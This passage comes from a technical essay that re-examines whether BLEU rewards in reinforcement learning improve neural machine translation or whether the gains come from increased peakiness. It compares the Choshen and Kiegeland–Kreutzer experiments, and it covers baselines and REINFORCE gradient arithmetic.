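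Repeated training does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of test sentences, because every run is scored on the same ones. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences gives about a 75% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 BLEU point. Smaller differences are harder to detect, and Choshen and colleagues reported no significance test.

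Even a real gain of 0.42 BLEU may not mean better translations. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, compared BLEU differences with human judgments for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When two systems differed by 0.27 BLEU, people preferred the higher-scoring one only about half the time. At 0.52 BLEU, this rose to 55%. These averages are somewhat too pessimistic here, because BLEU is more reliable for comparing a system with an improved version of itself. For such pairs, a 2-point gain agreed with human judgment about 90% of the time, compared with about 55% for unrelated systems. But the German–English experiment had no human ratings, so its results are evidence only about what raised BLEU.

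The small gain also limits how far the result extends. The model had already trained on the same data with full reference translations, so it had little left to learn from a BLEU reward, and the constant reward only had to match a very small improvement. Kiegeland and Kreutzer thought this might explain the constant reward's surprising success. The experiment covers one language pair in one direction, and does not show whether a constant reward could match the gains of two to seven points that weaker models had shown.

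Many of those larger gains came from minimum risk training, which Choshen and colleagues tested only in simulation, where its peakiness effect was small. With this method, a constant reward gives a zero gradient, because the renormalised probabilities of the sampled translations always add up to one and their expected reward is therefore the same whatever the parameters are. Rewarding every sample equally therefore cannot explain the results of Shen and colleagues or Edunov and colleagues.

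BLEU also influenced the constant-reward run because the researchers used BLEU on the development set to decide when to stop training. They mention that with a learning rate ten times higher, this procedure left the model unchanged, which implies that they kept the version with the best development score. Selecting that version favors changes that raise BLEU, so a run whose updates have no consistent direction can still finish slightly above its starting point. The paper does not show how much of the 0.41 gain came from this selection.

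The central finding still holds that the model did not need a BLEU reward to gain about 0.4 points. But peakiness may not have produced that gain, because the constant-reward run also trained the model on its own outputs, which Bahdanau and colleagues had already suggested could act as regularisation. The two runs may also have reached similar scores differently, with the BLEU reward improving some word choices and the constant reward raising the score in other ways.

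Choshen and colleagues reported the fall in entropy only for the model trained with the BLEU reward. For the constant-reward model, they showed that the ranks of the correct tokens had changed in a similar way, but they reported no measure of peakiness, so the translation results do not establish that this model became peakier. A more direct test, without reinforcement learning, would have been to lower the pretrained model's temperature until its average entropy was 2.82, decode the test set with beam search, and check whether BLEU rose to 30.7.

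## The case that the reward mattered

Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied in 2021 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They suspected that a BLEU reward had looked useless because Choshen and colleagues had tried it only on text that the model had already been trained on with full human translations. They repeated that kind of experiment and added one in which the model had to adapt to unfamiliar text. On the unfamiliar text, BLEU rewards raised the score by 1 to 7 points, and a constant reward did not raise it.

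### Two pretrained models

Kiegeland and Kreutzer ran all their reinforcement learning on IWSLT14, a collection of German–English talks that several earlier papers had also used, and varied the pretraining data. For in-domain adaptation, the model was pretrained on human translations of the same 159,000 sentences used for reinforcement learning. For cross-domain adaptation, it was pretrained on the 3.9 million sentence pairs of WMT15 but not on the talks. They scored every model on 6,750 held-out sentences from the talks.

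During REINFORCE training, the model sampled one translation of each sentence and received only its BLEU score. Kiegeland and Kreutzer wanted to imitate a person who rates translations but does not write better ones. They ran each of the following versions three times with different random seeds:

- Plain REINFORCE used the BLEU score as the reward, so it never pushed a sampled translation down.
- A second version subtracted a baseline.
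- A scaled version stretched the rewards in each batch to run from −0.5 to 0.5, using the formula (r − min) / (max − min) − 0.5. Rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, for example, became −0.5, −0.25 and 0.5.
- Two versions changed the sampling temperature, to 1.2 for more varied samples or 0.8 for less varied ones.
- The control gave every sample a reward of 1.

They also tried minimum risk training with five samples per sentence, and two runs that combined the baseline with a small change in temperature.

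### Small gains in-domain, large gains across domains

The BLEU scores are for a beam width of 5. The last row is for the cross-domain model trained directly on the human translations of the talks.

| Training | In-domain BLEU | Gain | Cross-domain BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 34.12 | | 20.35 | |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | +0.01 | 20.35 | 0.00 |
| Self-training | | | 20.35 | 0.00 |
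| BLEU reward, temperature 1.2 | 34.15 | +0.03 | 21.58 | +1.23 |
| BLEU reward, plain | 34.24 | +0.12 | 22.62 | +2.27 |
| BLEU reward, scaled | 34.30 | +0.18 | 23.50 | +3.15 |
| BLEU reward, temperature 0.8 | 34.26 | +0.14 | 23.71 | +3.36 |
| BLEU reward, baseline | 34.40 | +0.28 | 24.53 | +4.18 |
| BLEU reward, baseline and temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | +0.39 | 25.02 | +4.67 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | +0.56 | 27.08 | +6.73 |
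| Supervised fine-tuning | | | 29.38 | +9.03 |

In-domain, the plain BLEU reward beat the constant reward by 0.11 points. The difference is probably real because scores varied so little between runs, but it is too small for readers to notice in the translations. Across domains, the difference was 2.27 points, or 4.18 with the baseline, which helps by letting training make poor translations less likely.

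Minimum risk training produced about three quarters of the improvement that training directly on the human translations did. The model never saw those translations, but its rewards depended on them, so each reward carried a little information about them. A real user's rating might carry much less, as was the case with the eBay star ratings that Kreutzer and colleagues studied in 2018.

The cross-domain gains are too large to be noise. Plain REINFORCE varied most between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.56, and its average gain was four times that. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that human judges usually agree with a gain of this size between two versions of one system, but Kiegeland and Kreutzer did not ask anyone to rate the translations. The rewards also came from the same collection as the test sentences, so the models may have learned some of the collection's typical phrasing as well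 as how to translate better.

Better decoding cannot explain these gains either. Beam search with a width of 5 raised the pretrained cross-domain model's score from 19.74 to 20.35, and a width of 50 gave only 20.10. Minimum risk training reached 26.98 with greedy decoding alone. In-domain, the gains from reinforcement learning and beam search overlapped, as Bahdanau and colleagues had found. Minimum risk training added 1.03 points with greedy decoding, and beam search alone would have added 0.63 to the pretrained model.

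The two halves of the study differed in more than domain. The cross-domain model was half as wide as the in-domain one, its learning rate in the reinforcement stage was ten times higher, and it started from a much lower score. Any of these differences could have made its gains larger. They do not affect the comparison between a BLEU reward and a constant reward within the cross-domain experiment, which used the same pretrained model, sentences and learning rate for both rewards.

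### What happened to the constant-reward model

The constant reward's cross-domain score equals the pretrained model's to two decimals, with a standard deviation of zero over three runs. The same is true with greedy decoding, with a beam width of 50 and on the development set. Three runs with different random seeds would not get exactly the same score if training had changed the model. The development score probably never rose above its starting value, so early stopping returned the pretrained model each time. Choshen and colleagues had seen the same outcome when they set their learning rate too high.

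But according to the same row of the results, the constant reward raised the average probability of the top token by 115%, more than any other method. The appendix gives the rise as 0.521, which implies that the average went from about 0.45 to about 0.97. Such a model would be unlikely to match the pretrained model's BLEU score at every beam width. If training had sharpened every distribution without changing the order of the tokens, the greedy score would have stayed at 19.74, but beam search would have returned almost the same translations as greedy decoding because one token would have held nearly all the probability. The beam search score would then have moved towards 19.74 instead of staying at 20.35.

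The peakiness figures therefore probably describe a model from later in training, while the BLEU figures describe the model that early stopping selected. The results do not include the peaked model's BLEU score. It was presumably below 20.35, since scores fell under the constant reward, according to Kiegeland and Kreutzer's preprint.

The appendix also shows how the model got worse, by comparing the probability of each token in the human translations before and after training. On average, this probability fell by 0.123 under the constant reward and rose by 0.095 under the plain BLEU reward. Both rewards moved a lot of probability to the top ten tokens, with increases of 0.323 for the constant reward and 0.294 for BLEU, but the constant reward left the model's predictions nearly certain and often wrong.

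A learning rate that suits a BLEU reward might be too high for a constant one. In a check included in the preprint but not the published paper, Kiegeland and Kreutzer lowered the rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001. Scores with the constant reward then stopped falling and rose by an average of 0.09 BLEU. The comparison is incomplete because they did not report a BLEU reward at the lower rate, which might also have reduced the plain BLEU reward's gain of 2.27. Even so, with each reward at its best reported setting, the constant reward achieved only about 4% of the plain BLEU reward's improvement.

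### New sentences without a reward

Reinforcement learning also exposed the cross-domain model to 159,000 German sentences it had not seen before. Training on the new vocabulary and sentence patterns might have improved it regardless of the reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested this with self-training, in which the model translated the sentences and trained on its own translations as if they were correct. This exposed it to the same source text without any judgment of quality.

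Self-training ended at 20.35 BLEU with zero spread, so early stopping probably returned the pretrained model here too. Self-training raised the top token's probability by 99%. With the lower learning rate, the model became less peaked and gained 0.1 BLEU, almost the same as with the constant reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer concluded that neither the new inputs nor the added peakiness had produced the gains.

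Other researchers have had more success with self-training. The survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) cites work by Chinea-Ríos and colleagues, who adapted a model by training it on machine translations of text from the new domain. It also cites Gordon and Duh, who found that even strong general models could benefit from in-domain translations produced by a teacher model. Self-training gained about a point in the 2018 study by Wu and colleagues. A model that starts at 20 BLEU makes many errors, however, and the survey warns that self-training also reinforces a model's errors.

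The failure of self-training is therefore evidence about this model and these settings, and a better training method might have used the new sentences to improve the model. Kiegeland and Kreutzer do not describe how the model chose the translations it trained on. If it translated each sentence once at the start, it trained on less varied translations than a model that keeps drawing new samples. The constant-reward run avoids this problem because it used the same sampling procedure as the BLEU-reward run, and, like self-training, it gained no more than about 0.1.

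### Peakiness and BLEU side by side

If peakiness caused the improvement, the peakiest models should have improved the most. The next table orders the main cross-domain runs by how much the top token's average probability grew. The reference-token figures are absolute changes in probability. The appendix does not give these for self-training or supervised fine-tuning.

| Cross-domain training | Top token | Reference token | BLEU gain |
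|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | +115% | −0.123 | 0.00 |
| Minimum risk training | +104% | +0.126 | +6.73 |
| Self-training | +99% | | 0.00 |
| BLEU reward, temperature 0.8 | +95% | +0.102 | +3.36 |
| BLEU reward, baseline | +95% | +0.103 | +4.18 |
| BLEU reward, plain | +89% | +0.095 | +2.27 |
| BLEU reward, scaled | +88% | +0.098 | +3.15 |
| BLEU reward, temperature 1.2 | +79% | +0.082 | +1.23 |
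| Supervised fine-tuning | +25% | | +9.03 |

Across the table, peakiness predicts BLEU poorly. The constant reward and self-training sharpened the model about as much as minimum risk training did, but neither raised BLEU. Supervised fine-tuning raised BLEU the most, even though it sharpened the model least. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also note that the scaled reward gained almost a point more than the plain one with no additional peakiness.

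Peakiness and BLEU do rise together among the runs that used a BLEU reward. Lowering the temperature from 1.2 to 1 to 0.8 raised the growth of the top token from 79% to 89% to 95%, and the BLEU gain from 1.23 to 2.27 to 3.36. We would expect this pattern if sharpening helps. The only clear exception among these runs is the scaled reward, whose peakiness differs from the plain reward's by less than one percentage point.

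A successful reward would produce the same pattern, however, because it also makes the model more certain. The change in the probability of the reference tokens, the words of the human translation, helps to separate the two explanations. BLEU rose when the added certainty went to those words. The appendix gives the change in probability for seven runs, and ranking them by it produces exactly the same order as ranking them by BLEU, from the constant reward at the bottom to minimum risk training at the top. Some neighbouring values are too close to distinguish, but the constant reward is far from all the others.

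The researchers attribute the benefit of a lower temperature to the model's unfamiliarity with the talks. At a temperature of 1, the model draws many poor words on unfamiliar text, and a plain BLEU reward slightly raises the probability of even a poor translation. A lower temperature produces fewer such samples. The published paper attributes this effect to "lower entropy on the new data", which looks like a mistake, because lower entropy would mean the model was more certain. In the preprint, Kiegeland and Kreutzer instead write that the model is less familiar with the new data, which fits the appendix better. The appendix figures imply that the top token started with an average probability of about 0.45 in the cross-domain model and about 0.66 in the in-domain one.

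Extra peakiness made little difference in the in-domain runs, where the model had already been trained on similar text. Temperatures of 1.2, 1 and 0.8 raised the top token's probability by 17%, 25% and 30%. The scores were 34.15, 34.24 and 34.26 with beam search, and 33.88, 33.84 and 33.80 with greedy decoding, where the peakiest model scored slightly lowest. Yehudai and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original critique, later measured entropy, which is lower for peakier models, before and after minimum risk training. With a standard vocabulary it went from 0.258 to 0.264, so their model improved without becoming peakier. They had kept some supervised training, which may have stopped the entropy from falling.

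Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, had already tested whether the added certainty favours correct translations. They trained a German–English model on medical text, fine-tuned it with minimum risk training and gave it sentences from other fields. For each sentence, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the words of the correct translation with those it gave to an unrelated English sentence of the same length. After the first few words, the pretrained model gave the two about equal probabilities. Minimum risk training raised both, but it raised those of the correct translation more. As in the cross-domain experiment, the model became more certain overall but also better at distinguishing correct translations from incorrect ones.

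### Why the first experiment came out differently

According to Kiegeland and Kreutzer, Choshen and colleagues got the earlier result because their model had already seen human translations of its training sentences, so a reward could add little. The Heidelberg University blog post had similarly noted that earlier papers reported large gains from reinforcement learning when a model had not trained on the test domain, or when they combined the reward with supervised training, and that the gains disappeared without these conditions.

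Several other results fit this explanation. Yehudai and colleagues used minimum risk training on translation from German, Czech, Russian and Turkish into English, with the same domain in both training stages, and gained between 0.17 and 0.6 BLEU with a standard vocabulary. On the same collection of talks that Kiegeland and Kreutzer used, Wang and Sennrich gained 0.5 points in-domain with minimum risk training, from 34.7 to 35.2, which is close to the later in-domain gain of 0.56.

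Wang and Sennrich also found larger gains on unfamiliar text than on familiar text, although their models received no rewards from the unfamiliar domains. With label smoothing, their medical model scored 58.9 on medical text before minimum risk training and 58.8 after it. Its average score on computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles rose from 11.2 to 12.0. A German–Romansh model trained on legal text gained nothing on law and 0.7 points on blogs. People who read the German–English output on unfamiliar text found that the share of hallucinations, meaning fluent translations unrelated to the source sentence, fell from 33% to 26%.

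Wang and Sennrich attribute these gains to training on the model's own outputs, which reduces exposure bias. The gains cannot come from learning the preferences of the new domains, because the rewards were all for medical or legal translations. Their experiment is good evidence that a test on familiar text can miss a real improvement, but it does not show how much of the improvement depended on accurate rewards, because they did not run a version with uninformative ones.

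Kiegeland and Kreutzer's explanation accounts for the small in-domain gain from a BLEU reward, but not for the gain of 0.41 that Choshen and colleagues obtained from a constant reward. If the model had little left to learn, a constant reward, which carries no information, should have added nothing, and in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's own in-domain experiment it added 0.01. The discrepancy cannot come from the studies' different methods of calculating BLEU rewards, because a constant reward does not involve BLEU. It must have another cause, such as the data, the model, the learning rate or the stopping rule.

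Kiegeland and Kreutzer's in-domain run also had little chance of reproducing the earlier effect. Their constant reward raised the top token's probability by only about 1%, compared with 25% for the plain BLEU reward, and the development score was the same as before training. In Choshen and colleagues' experiment, the constant reward had changed the ranking of the correct tokens about as much as the BLEU reward had. Kiegeland and Kreutzer did not run reinforcement learning on the WMT15 sentences, which would have repeated the original experiment most closely. They showed that a constant reward cannot replace a BLEU reward when the model has much to learn, but they did not find out where the earlier 0.41 points came from.

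## How a constant reward can change a model, and whether that helps translation

On average, a constant reward should not move a model at all. If every translation earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is 1 whatever the parameters are, and the REINFORCE formula gives an average gradient of zero:

Σ P(y | x) × ∇ log P(y | x) = Σ ∇P(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to one. Choshen and colleagues point this out, but their constant-reward model still changed, and so did the one that Kiegeland and Kreutzer trained on unfamiliar text. The formula describes the average over every output the model could draw. In training, the model draws one output at a time, and almost any single draw changes the parameters.

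### A random walk between two tokens

Suppose a model samples one of two tokens, A with probability 0.8 or B with probability 0.2. Every sample receives a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1.

- If the model draws A, the score of A rises by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and the score of B falls by 0.02. The gap between them grows by 0.04, and the probability of A rises to 0.806.
- If the model draws B, the score of B rises by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the score of A falls by 0.08. The gap shrinks by 0.16, and the probability of A drops to 0.773.

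A comes up four times as often as B, but each draw of B changes the gap four times as much, so the expected change in the gap is 0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.

Counting the updates that make a model more certain can overstate sharpening, because the rarer updates in the other direction are larger. Choshen and colleagues presented such a count for their one-token simulation, where most single steps raised the probability of the top token. In the two-token example, four updates out of five make the model more certain, but the average probability of A after one step is 0.7997, slightly lower than before, and the average entropy falls only from 0.5004 to 0.5003.

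Over many steps, the gap follows a random walk with no preferred direction, but its pace depends on where it is:

| Probability of A | Change in gap after drawing A | Change in gap after drawing B | Typical change (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.100 | −0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | +0.040 | −0.160 | 0.080 |
| 0.99 | +0.002 | −0.198 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | +0.0002 | −0.1998 | 0.006 |

When A has a probability of 0.99, the model draws A about 99 times for every B, and each draw of A barely changes the probabilities. The random walk slows down whenever one token is close to certain, so after long training the model will probably be in such a state. A constant reward can therefore produce a very peaked model even though no update pushes it towards peakiness on average.

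The favoured token is often the wrong one. Because the expected gap never changes, we can calculate how often each token ends up favoured. The gap starts at 1.39. It is 4.60 when A has a probability of 0.99, and −4.60 when A has a probability of 0.01. For the average to stay at 1.39, the walk must reach 4.60 first in about 65% of runs and −4.60 first in about 35%. If A was the right word 80% of the time and B the rest, the model's top choice would be right only 59% of the time once the gap had reached either value. The cross-domain model of Kiegeland and Kreutzer probably deteriorated in this way under a constant reward.

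In the two-token model, this takes roughly 6,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and about a hundred times as many at 0.01.

A real reward usually combines information about which option is better with a constant that reinforces whatever is chosen, and the constant can outweigh the information. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested a choice between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0. A baseline of −1 turned the rewards into 2 and 1, so every draw reinforced the chosen option. Within 200 steps, 5% of runs settled on the worse option at the smallest of three step sizes, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. Another experiment, with three options, compared two baselines that gave the gradient the same variance. Some runs settled on the second-best option with the lower baseline, which makes more of the rewards positive, while every run found the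 best option with the higher one.

Chung and colleagues call this tendency committal behaviour. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) cites early evidence that a baseline may help more by reducing it than by reducing noise. Both papers mostly study a variant called natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the chosen option and so doesn't slow down near certainty. Plain REINFORCE is less prone to getting stuck. If the two-token model drew A 1,000 times in a row, the probability of A would be only 0.995, and B would eventually come up again.

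### What the optimiser and shared parameters add

Both translation experiments used Adam. Under a constant reward, the gradient is pure noise. Averaging over a larger batch shrinks the noise, but Adam divides by the recent size of the gradients, which scales the noise back up, so the parameters keep moving at nearly full speed.

After n updates of pure noise, a parameter has moved about η√n from its starting point, where η is the learning rate. If every gradient points the same way, it moves about ηn. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and 10,000 updates, these distances are 0.01 and 1. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth and training ten times as long would therefore leave the effect of a consistent signal unchanged but reduce the random movement by a factor of about three. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's constant reward stopped doing harm when they lowered the rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001, as one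 would expect if noise had caused the damage.

Adam can also upset the balance between frequent small pushes and rare large ones. Its first update moves every score by the full learning rate, however small the gradient. In the two-token example, the gap would then grow by 0.2 after drawing A and shrink by 0.2 after drawing B, an average drift of 0.12 towards the likelier token. Most of this drift disappears in later updates, because Adam then divides by an average over about a thousand past gradients, which hardly depends on the latest draw. The drift can return for tokens that come up less than about once in a thousand updates.

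This effect may have inflated the sharpening in Choshen and colleagues' simulation. One step of plain REINFORCE at their learning rate of 0.1 should lower the average entropy by about 0.002 at most, but they reported a fall from 2.9 to 2.85. Rounding could explain some of the difference. A first Adam step would also produce a fall of about the reported size, but they mention Adam only as the optimiser for the translation system.

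With a constant reward, the average gradient is zero for any network, so shared parameters add no drift and only spread each random update to similar sentences. Choshen and colleagues estimated that normal training amounts to about a million steps of their simulation, based on about 100,000 sampled tokens per pass, about 30 passes, and the third of contexts in which the model's first choice is wrong. This estimate treats every such token as an update to the same distribution. In a real network, updates carry over only partly from one context to another, so the sharpening in any one context should be slower.

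### What sharpening does to a translation

If training sharpened all the model's distributions uniformly, as lowering the temperature does, greedy translations would stay the same. A BLEU gain under greedy decoding therefore means that training changed how the model ranks some tokens.

However, beam search translations can change. Suppose a translation can begin with "the" or "a", and each has two possible continuations. The table shows the better continuation of each.

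| | Probability of first word | Probability of continuation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the", temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| "a", temperature 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| "the", temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| "a", temperature 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

At a temperature of 1, beam search returns the translation that starts with "a", but at 0.5 it returns the one that starts with "the", which greedy decoding also chooses. As the temperature approaches zero, beam search always returns the greedy translation. Beam search usually gets a higher BLEU score than greedy decoding, so strong sharpening should usually lower beam search's score.

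Mild sharpening could still help if beam search is finding translations that are probable but bad, which does happen, especially with wide beams. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer widened the beam from 5 to 50, their two pretrained models each lost about a quarter of a BLEU point. After plain REINFORCE with a BLEU reward, the losses were 0.08 in-domain and 0.02 across domains. Sharpening might have helped reduce the losses by making the wide search behave more like greedy decoding, although Kiegeland and Kreutzer credit the model's exposure to its own outputs during training. Libovický considered it "pure luck" that beam search finds good translations at all, since they are not the most probable ones under the model.

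A gain of 0.4 points from sharpening alone would still be surprising. Choshen and colleagues do not state how they decoded their test translations, but the setup they replicated used a beam width of 4, and this problem is usually small at that width. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's pretrained models, decoding with a beam of 5 scored only about 0.6 points higher than greedy decoding.

The ranks of the correct tokens are also evidence against uniform sharpening, because a change in temperature cannot alter any token's rank. After training with the constant reward, Choshen and colleagues' model ranked the correct token first more often than before and second less often, much as it did after training with the BLEU reward.

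Random updates can change which token a model ranks first, because they sometimes swap two tokens with similar scores. But they should not improve the ranking on average. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39 and these are accurate, swapping them makes its first choice right 39% of the time instead of 41%. Something else in the experiment must have favoured the correct tokens, either during training or when the researchers chose which version of the model to keep.

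### Why evidence from sampled text transfers poorly

The expectation that peakier models score higher came from Caccia and colleagues' experiments with randomly sampled text. At a temperature of 2, a model trained on news articles wrote sentences that made no sense. At 1, its sentences were grammatical but often incoherent, and at 0.7 they were mostly good. At 0, it wrote the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

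A lower temperature makes odd words rarer in samples, but a translation system has little to gain from this because greedy decoding and beam search already avoid those words.

BLEU also measured something different in these experiments. The model had no source sentence to translate, so Caccia and colleagues counted how many of the model's word sequences appeared anywhere in a large collection of real news text. Common phrases score well on this measure. On sequences of up to five words, the model scored 0.32 at a temperature of 0.8, while real sentences from the training data scored 0.23. To get consistently good samples, the researchers had to lower the temperature until the model's score was twice that of real text. They took this as a sign that BLEU is not always a good measure of quality. In translation, BLEU compares the output with the reference for one particular sentence, so a common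 phrase raises the score only if it also appears in that reference.

Caccia and colleagues' broader argument is still a useful warning about reinforcement learning. Most of the text generators they compared with ordinary language models learned through REINFORCE. In their own version of such a generator, entropy dropped sharply as soon as REINFORCE training began. They suggested that lower entropy had made these generators look better than ordinary language models. This explanation works because both kinds of model generated text by sampling.

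The rewards during training are also scores of randomly sampled translations, so a rising reward curve does not show that users would get better translations.

### Other ways to gain without a reward

Under a constant reward, each REINFORCE update is identical to a supervised update that treats the sampled translation as correct, so the method is a form of self-training. Self-training might improve a model even if nobody judges its outputs. But if the model draws fresh samples from its current distribution, these updates average to zero, so on average the model learns nothing from them.

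Self-training pushes a model in a consistent direction only when the outputs come from a different distribution than the one being trained. If the two-token model trained on its greedy output, it would always see A, so the gap would grow by 0.04 at the first step and never shrink. Training on beam search outputs sharpens a model in a similar way. Training on a fixed set of random samples from the original model has the opposite effect, since it keeps pulling the model back towards its starting point.

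Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can also cause such a mismatch by accident. If a program samples translations from the full network but applies dropout when it computes the update, a constant reward no longer gives an average gradient of zero. It trains the network with dropout to imitate the full one, which could make the model more robust. Both studies used dropout, at rates of 0.1 and 0.3, but neither reports whether it was active during sampling.

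Additional supervised training is another possible cause. Yang and colleagues, whose setup Choshen and colleagues followed, found that policy gradient updates alone made training unstable, so they followed each one with a supervised update that gave the human translation a reward of 1. Choshen and colleagues write that they replicated the other settings of that experiment exactly, but do not mention these supervised updates. If they included the supervised updates, half the updates in the constant-reward run trained the model on human translations.

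Those updates could have helped even though supervised training had stopped improving the model. Choshen and colleagues pretrained it with the RMSProp optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01, then switched to Adam at 0.005 with a gradual decay. Networks often improve further when the learning rate falls after a plateau.

Choosing the final model by its development score could also have contributed, since each run produced about 30 versions. Part of a gain selected this way applies only to the development sentences. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's in-domain experiment, the five single-sample methods with a BLEU reward and no combined settings gained an average of 0.26 points on the development set but only 0.15 on the test set.

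Yang and colleagues also averaged the parameters of five saved versions around the best one. Averaging cancels some of the random movement between versions and often raises BLEU. If Choshen and colleagues averaged their models after reinforcement learning but not before it, the averaging alone could have produced some of the gain.

### The two constant-reward experiments compared

The constant reward added 0.41 BLEU points in Choshen and colleagues' experiment and practically nothing in either of Kiegeland and Kreutzer's two. All three experiments used Transformers of the same depth to translate from German to English, but differed in many other ways.

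| | Choshen and colleagues | Kiegeland and Kreutzer, in-domain | Kiegeland and Kreutzer, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | WMT15 | Talks | WMT15 |
| Reinforcement learning data | WMT15 | Talks | Talks |
| Network width | 512 | 256 | 128 |
| Dropout | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pretraining optimiser | RMSProp, rate 0.01 | Adam, rate 0.0003, lowered at plateaus | Adam, rate 0.0003, lowered at plateaus |
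| Reinforcement learning optimiser | Adam, rate 0.005, with warm-up and decay | Adam, rate 0.00001 | Adam, rate 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 256, unit not given | 128 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Usual reward | Separate for each token | One per sentence | One per sentence |
| Stopping rule | Ten evaluations without a gain in development BLEU | Not stated, apparently best development BLEU | Not stated, apparently best development BLEU |

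The way of assigning rewards cannot explain the disagreement, because with a constant reward every token receives a 1 either way.

The domain is also an unlikely explanation. Choshen and colleagues used the same data for pretraining and reinforcement learning, as did Kiegeland and Kreutzer in their in-domain experiment. But the amount of pretraining differed. The in-domain model could make up to 100 passes over the talks, a much smaller collection, and its learning rate fell at each plateau. It therefore probably had less to gain from further supervised training than a model trained on millions of sentence pairs at a high learning rate.

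The learning rate is a stronger candidate. A rate of 0.005 is 500 times Kiegeland and Kreutzer's in-domain rate and 50 times their cross-domain rate, which was already high enough for a constant reward to damage the model. The rate in the earlier experiment was probably much lower than 0.005, because it rose from near zero over 4,000 warm-up steps. If each batch contained 256 sentences, 30 passes over 5,000 sentences would take only about 600 updates, and with a linear warm-up the rate would never have exceeded 0.00075. If each batch contained 256 tokens, there would have been nearly 12,000 updates, most of them after the warm-up.

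Kiegeland and Kreutzer might have reproduced a small gain with an intermediate learning rate. At 0.00001, their in-domain model hardly changed, and at 0.0001, their cross-domain model changed so much that it got worse. But the learning rate only controls how much the model changes, so an intermediate rate wouldn't explain why random changes would improve it.

The stopping rule could have produced the gain by keeping a version of the model that happened to score well. This would explain why the gain was small, but it would not easily explain why Choshen and colleagues found it stable across trials and pretrained models. The same kind of selection apparently produced almost no gain in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments.

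A consistent gain is easier to explain if training pushed the model in a consistent direction. Supervised updates left over from Yang and colleagues' setup would have done this, and so would a mismatch caused by dropout. A run with a reward of 0 for every sampled translation would help separate the two, because REINFORCE would then change nothing and any remaining gain would have to come from supervised updates or from averaging saved versions.

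Choshen and colleagues did not report such a run, but when they subtracted a constant so that the reward averaged zero, the model stopped learning. Supervised updates would have continued to train it, so this result is evidence against that explanation. An accidental mismatch fits the result better, because its effect is proportional to the average reward and disappears when the average is zero.

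## What is left when the average reward is subtracted

In theory, subtracting a constant from the reward, as Choshen and colleagues did, should make no difference on average. A constant reward adds nothing to the average gradient, and the same is true of any baseline b that does not depend on which translation the model happens to draw:

Σ P(y | x) × (r(y) − b) × ∇ log P(y | x) = ∇R(θ) − b × Σ ∇P(y | x) = ∇R(θ)

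With the average reward as the baseline, only the deviations from it are left, so on average a model learns from these alone. But the constant part of the reward still affects each single update. In the "Haus" example, the rewards are 0.8 for "home", 0.4 for "house" and 0.2 for "building", with an average of 0.48. With a learning rate of 1, the score of "home" changes as follows:

| Word the model draws | Probability | Raw reward | Reward minus 0.48 |
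|---|---|---|---|
| "home" | 0.3 | +0.560 | +0.224 |
| "house" | 0.5 | −0.120 | +0.024 |
| "building" | 0.2 | −0.060 | +0.084 |
| Average change | | +0.096 | +0.096 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.305 | 0.087 |

With the raw reward, the score of "home" falls on 70% of draws, even though "home" is the best word. After the average reward is subtracted, every draw raises the score. The average change is the same in both cases, but estimating it equally well with the raw reward would take about twelve times as many draws.

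Baselines are usually used to reduce noise, but Chung and colleagues found that the least noisy baseline is not always the best. In their three-option experiment, some runs using the baseline that minimised the noise settled on the second-best option. With the average reward as the baseline, the updates were noisier, but every run found the best option. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* proves that this baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, since the noise has no upper limit with or without it. Both results are for natural policy gradient, whereas the translation experiments used plain REINFORCE.

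### Opposite results in translation

When Choshen and colleagues centred the reward on zero, their translation model stopped learning. They took this as a hint that its earlier gains came from something other than the information in the reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer subtracted a running average of past rewards and scored 0.16 points higher in-domain and 1.91 points higher across domains than with the plain BLEU reward.

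Choshen and colleagues' inference is reasonable for their own experiment, but they mention the result only in their discussion, without a score or a learning curve. The model may have barely changed, or it may have got worse until early stopping restored the original model.

In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments, subtracting most of the constant part of the reward made the gains larger, so the deviations from the average must have produced the gains. The subtraction also did not make the cross-domain model less peaky, so the sharpening did not depend on rewarding every sample. They also tried a learned baseline but, like Wu and colleagues in 2018, found no benefit.

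Some of the earliest gains also came from centred rewards. Ranzato and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the average reward, which a linear model computed from the network's internal state. At Google, Wu and colleagues sampled 15 translations of each source sentence and subtracted their mean reward. This makes a constant reward zero, so rewarding every sampled translation equally cannot explain Google's gain of about one point on English–French. However, some supervised training continued alongside the reinforcement learning and may have contributed to the gain.

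### The baseline inside minimum risk training

Minimum risk training subtracts an average automatically. It draws a set S of translations and maximises R̃ = Σ Q(y) × r(y), where Q(y) is P(y | x)^α divided by Z, the sum of P(y | x)^α over the set. The gradient of Q is

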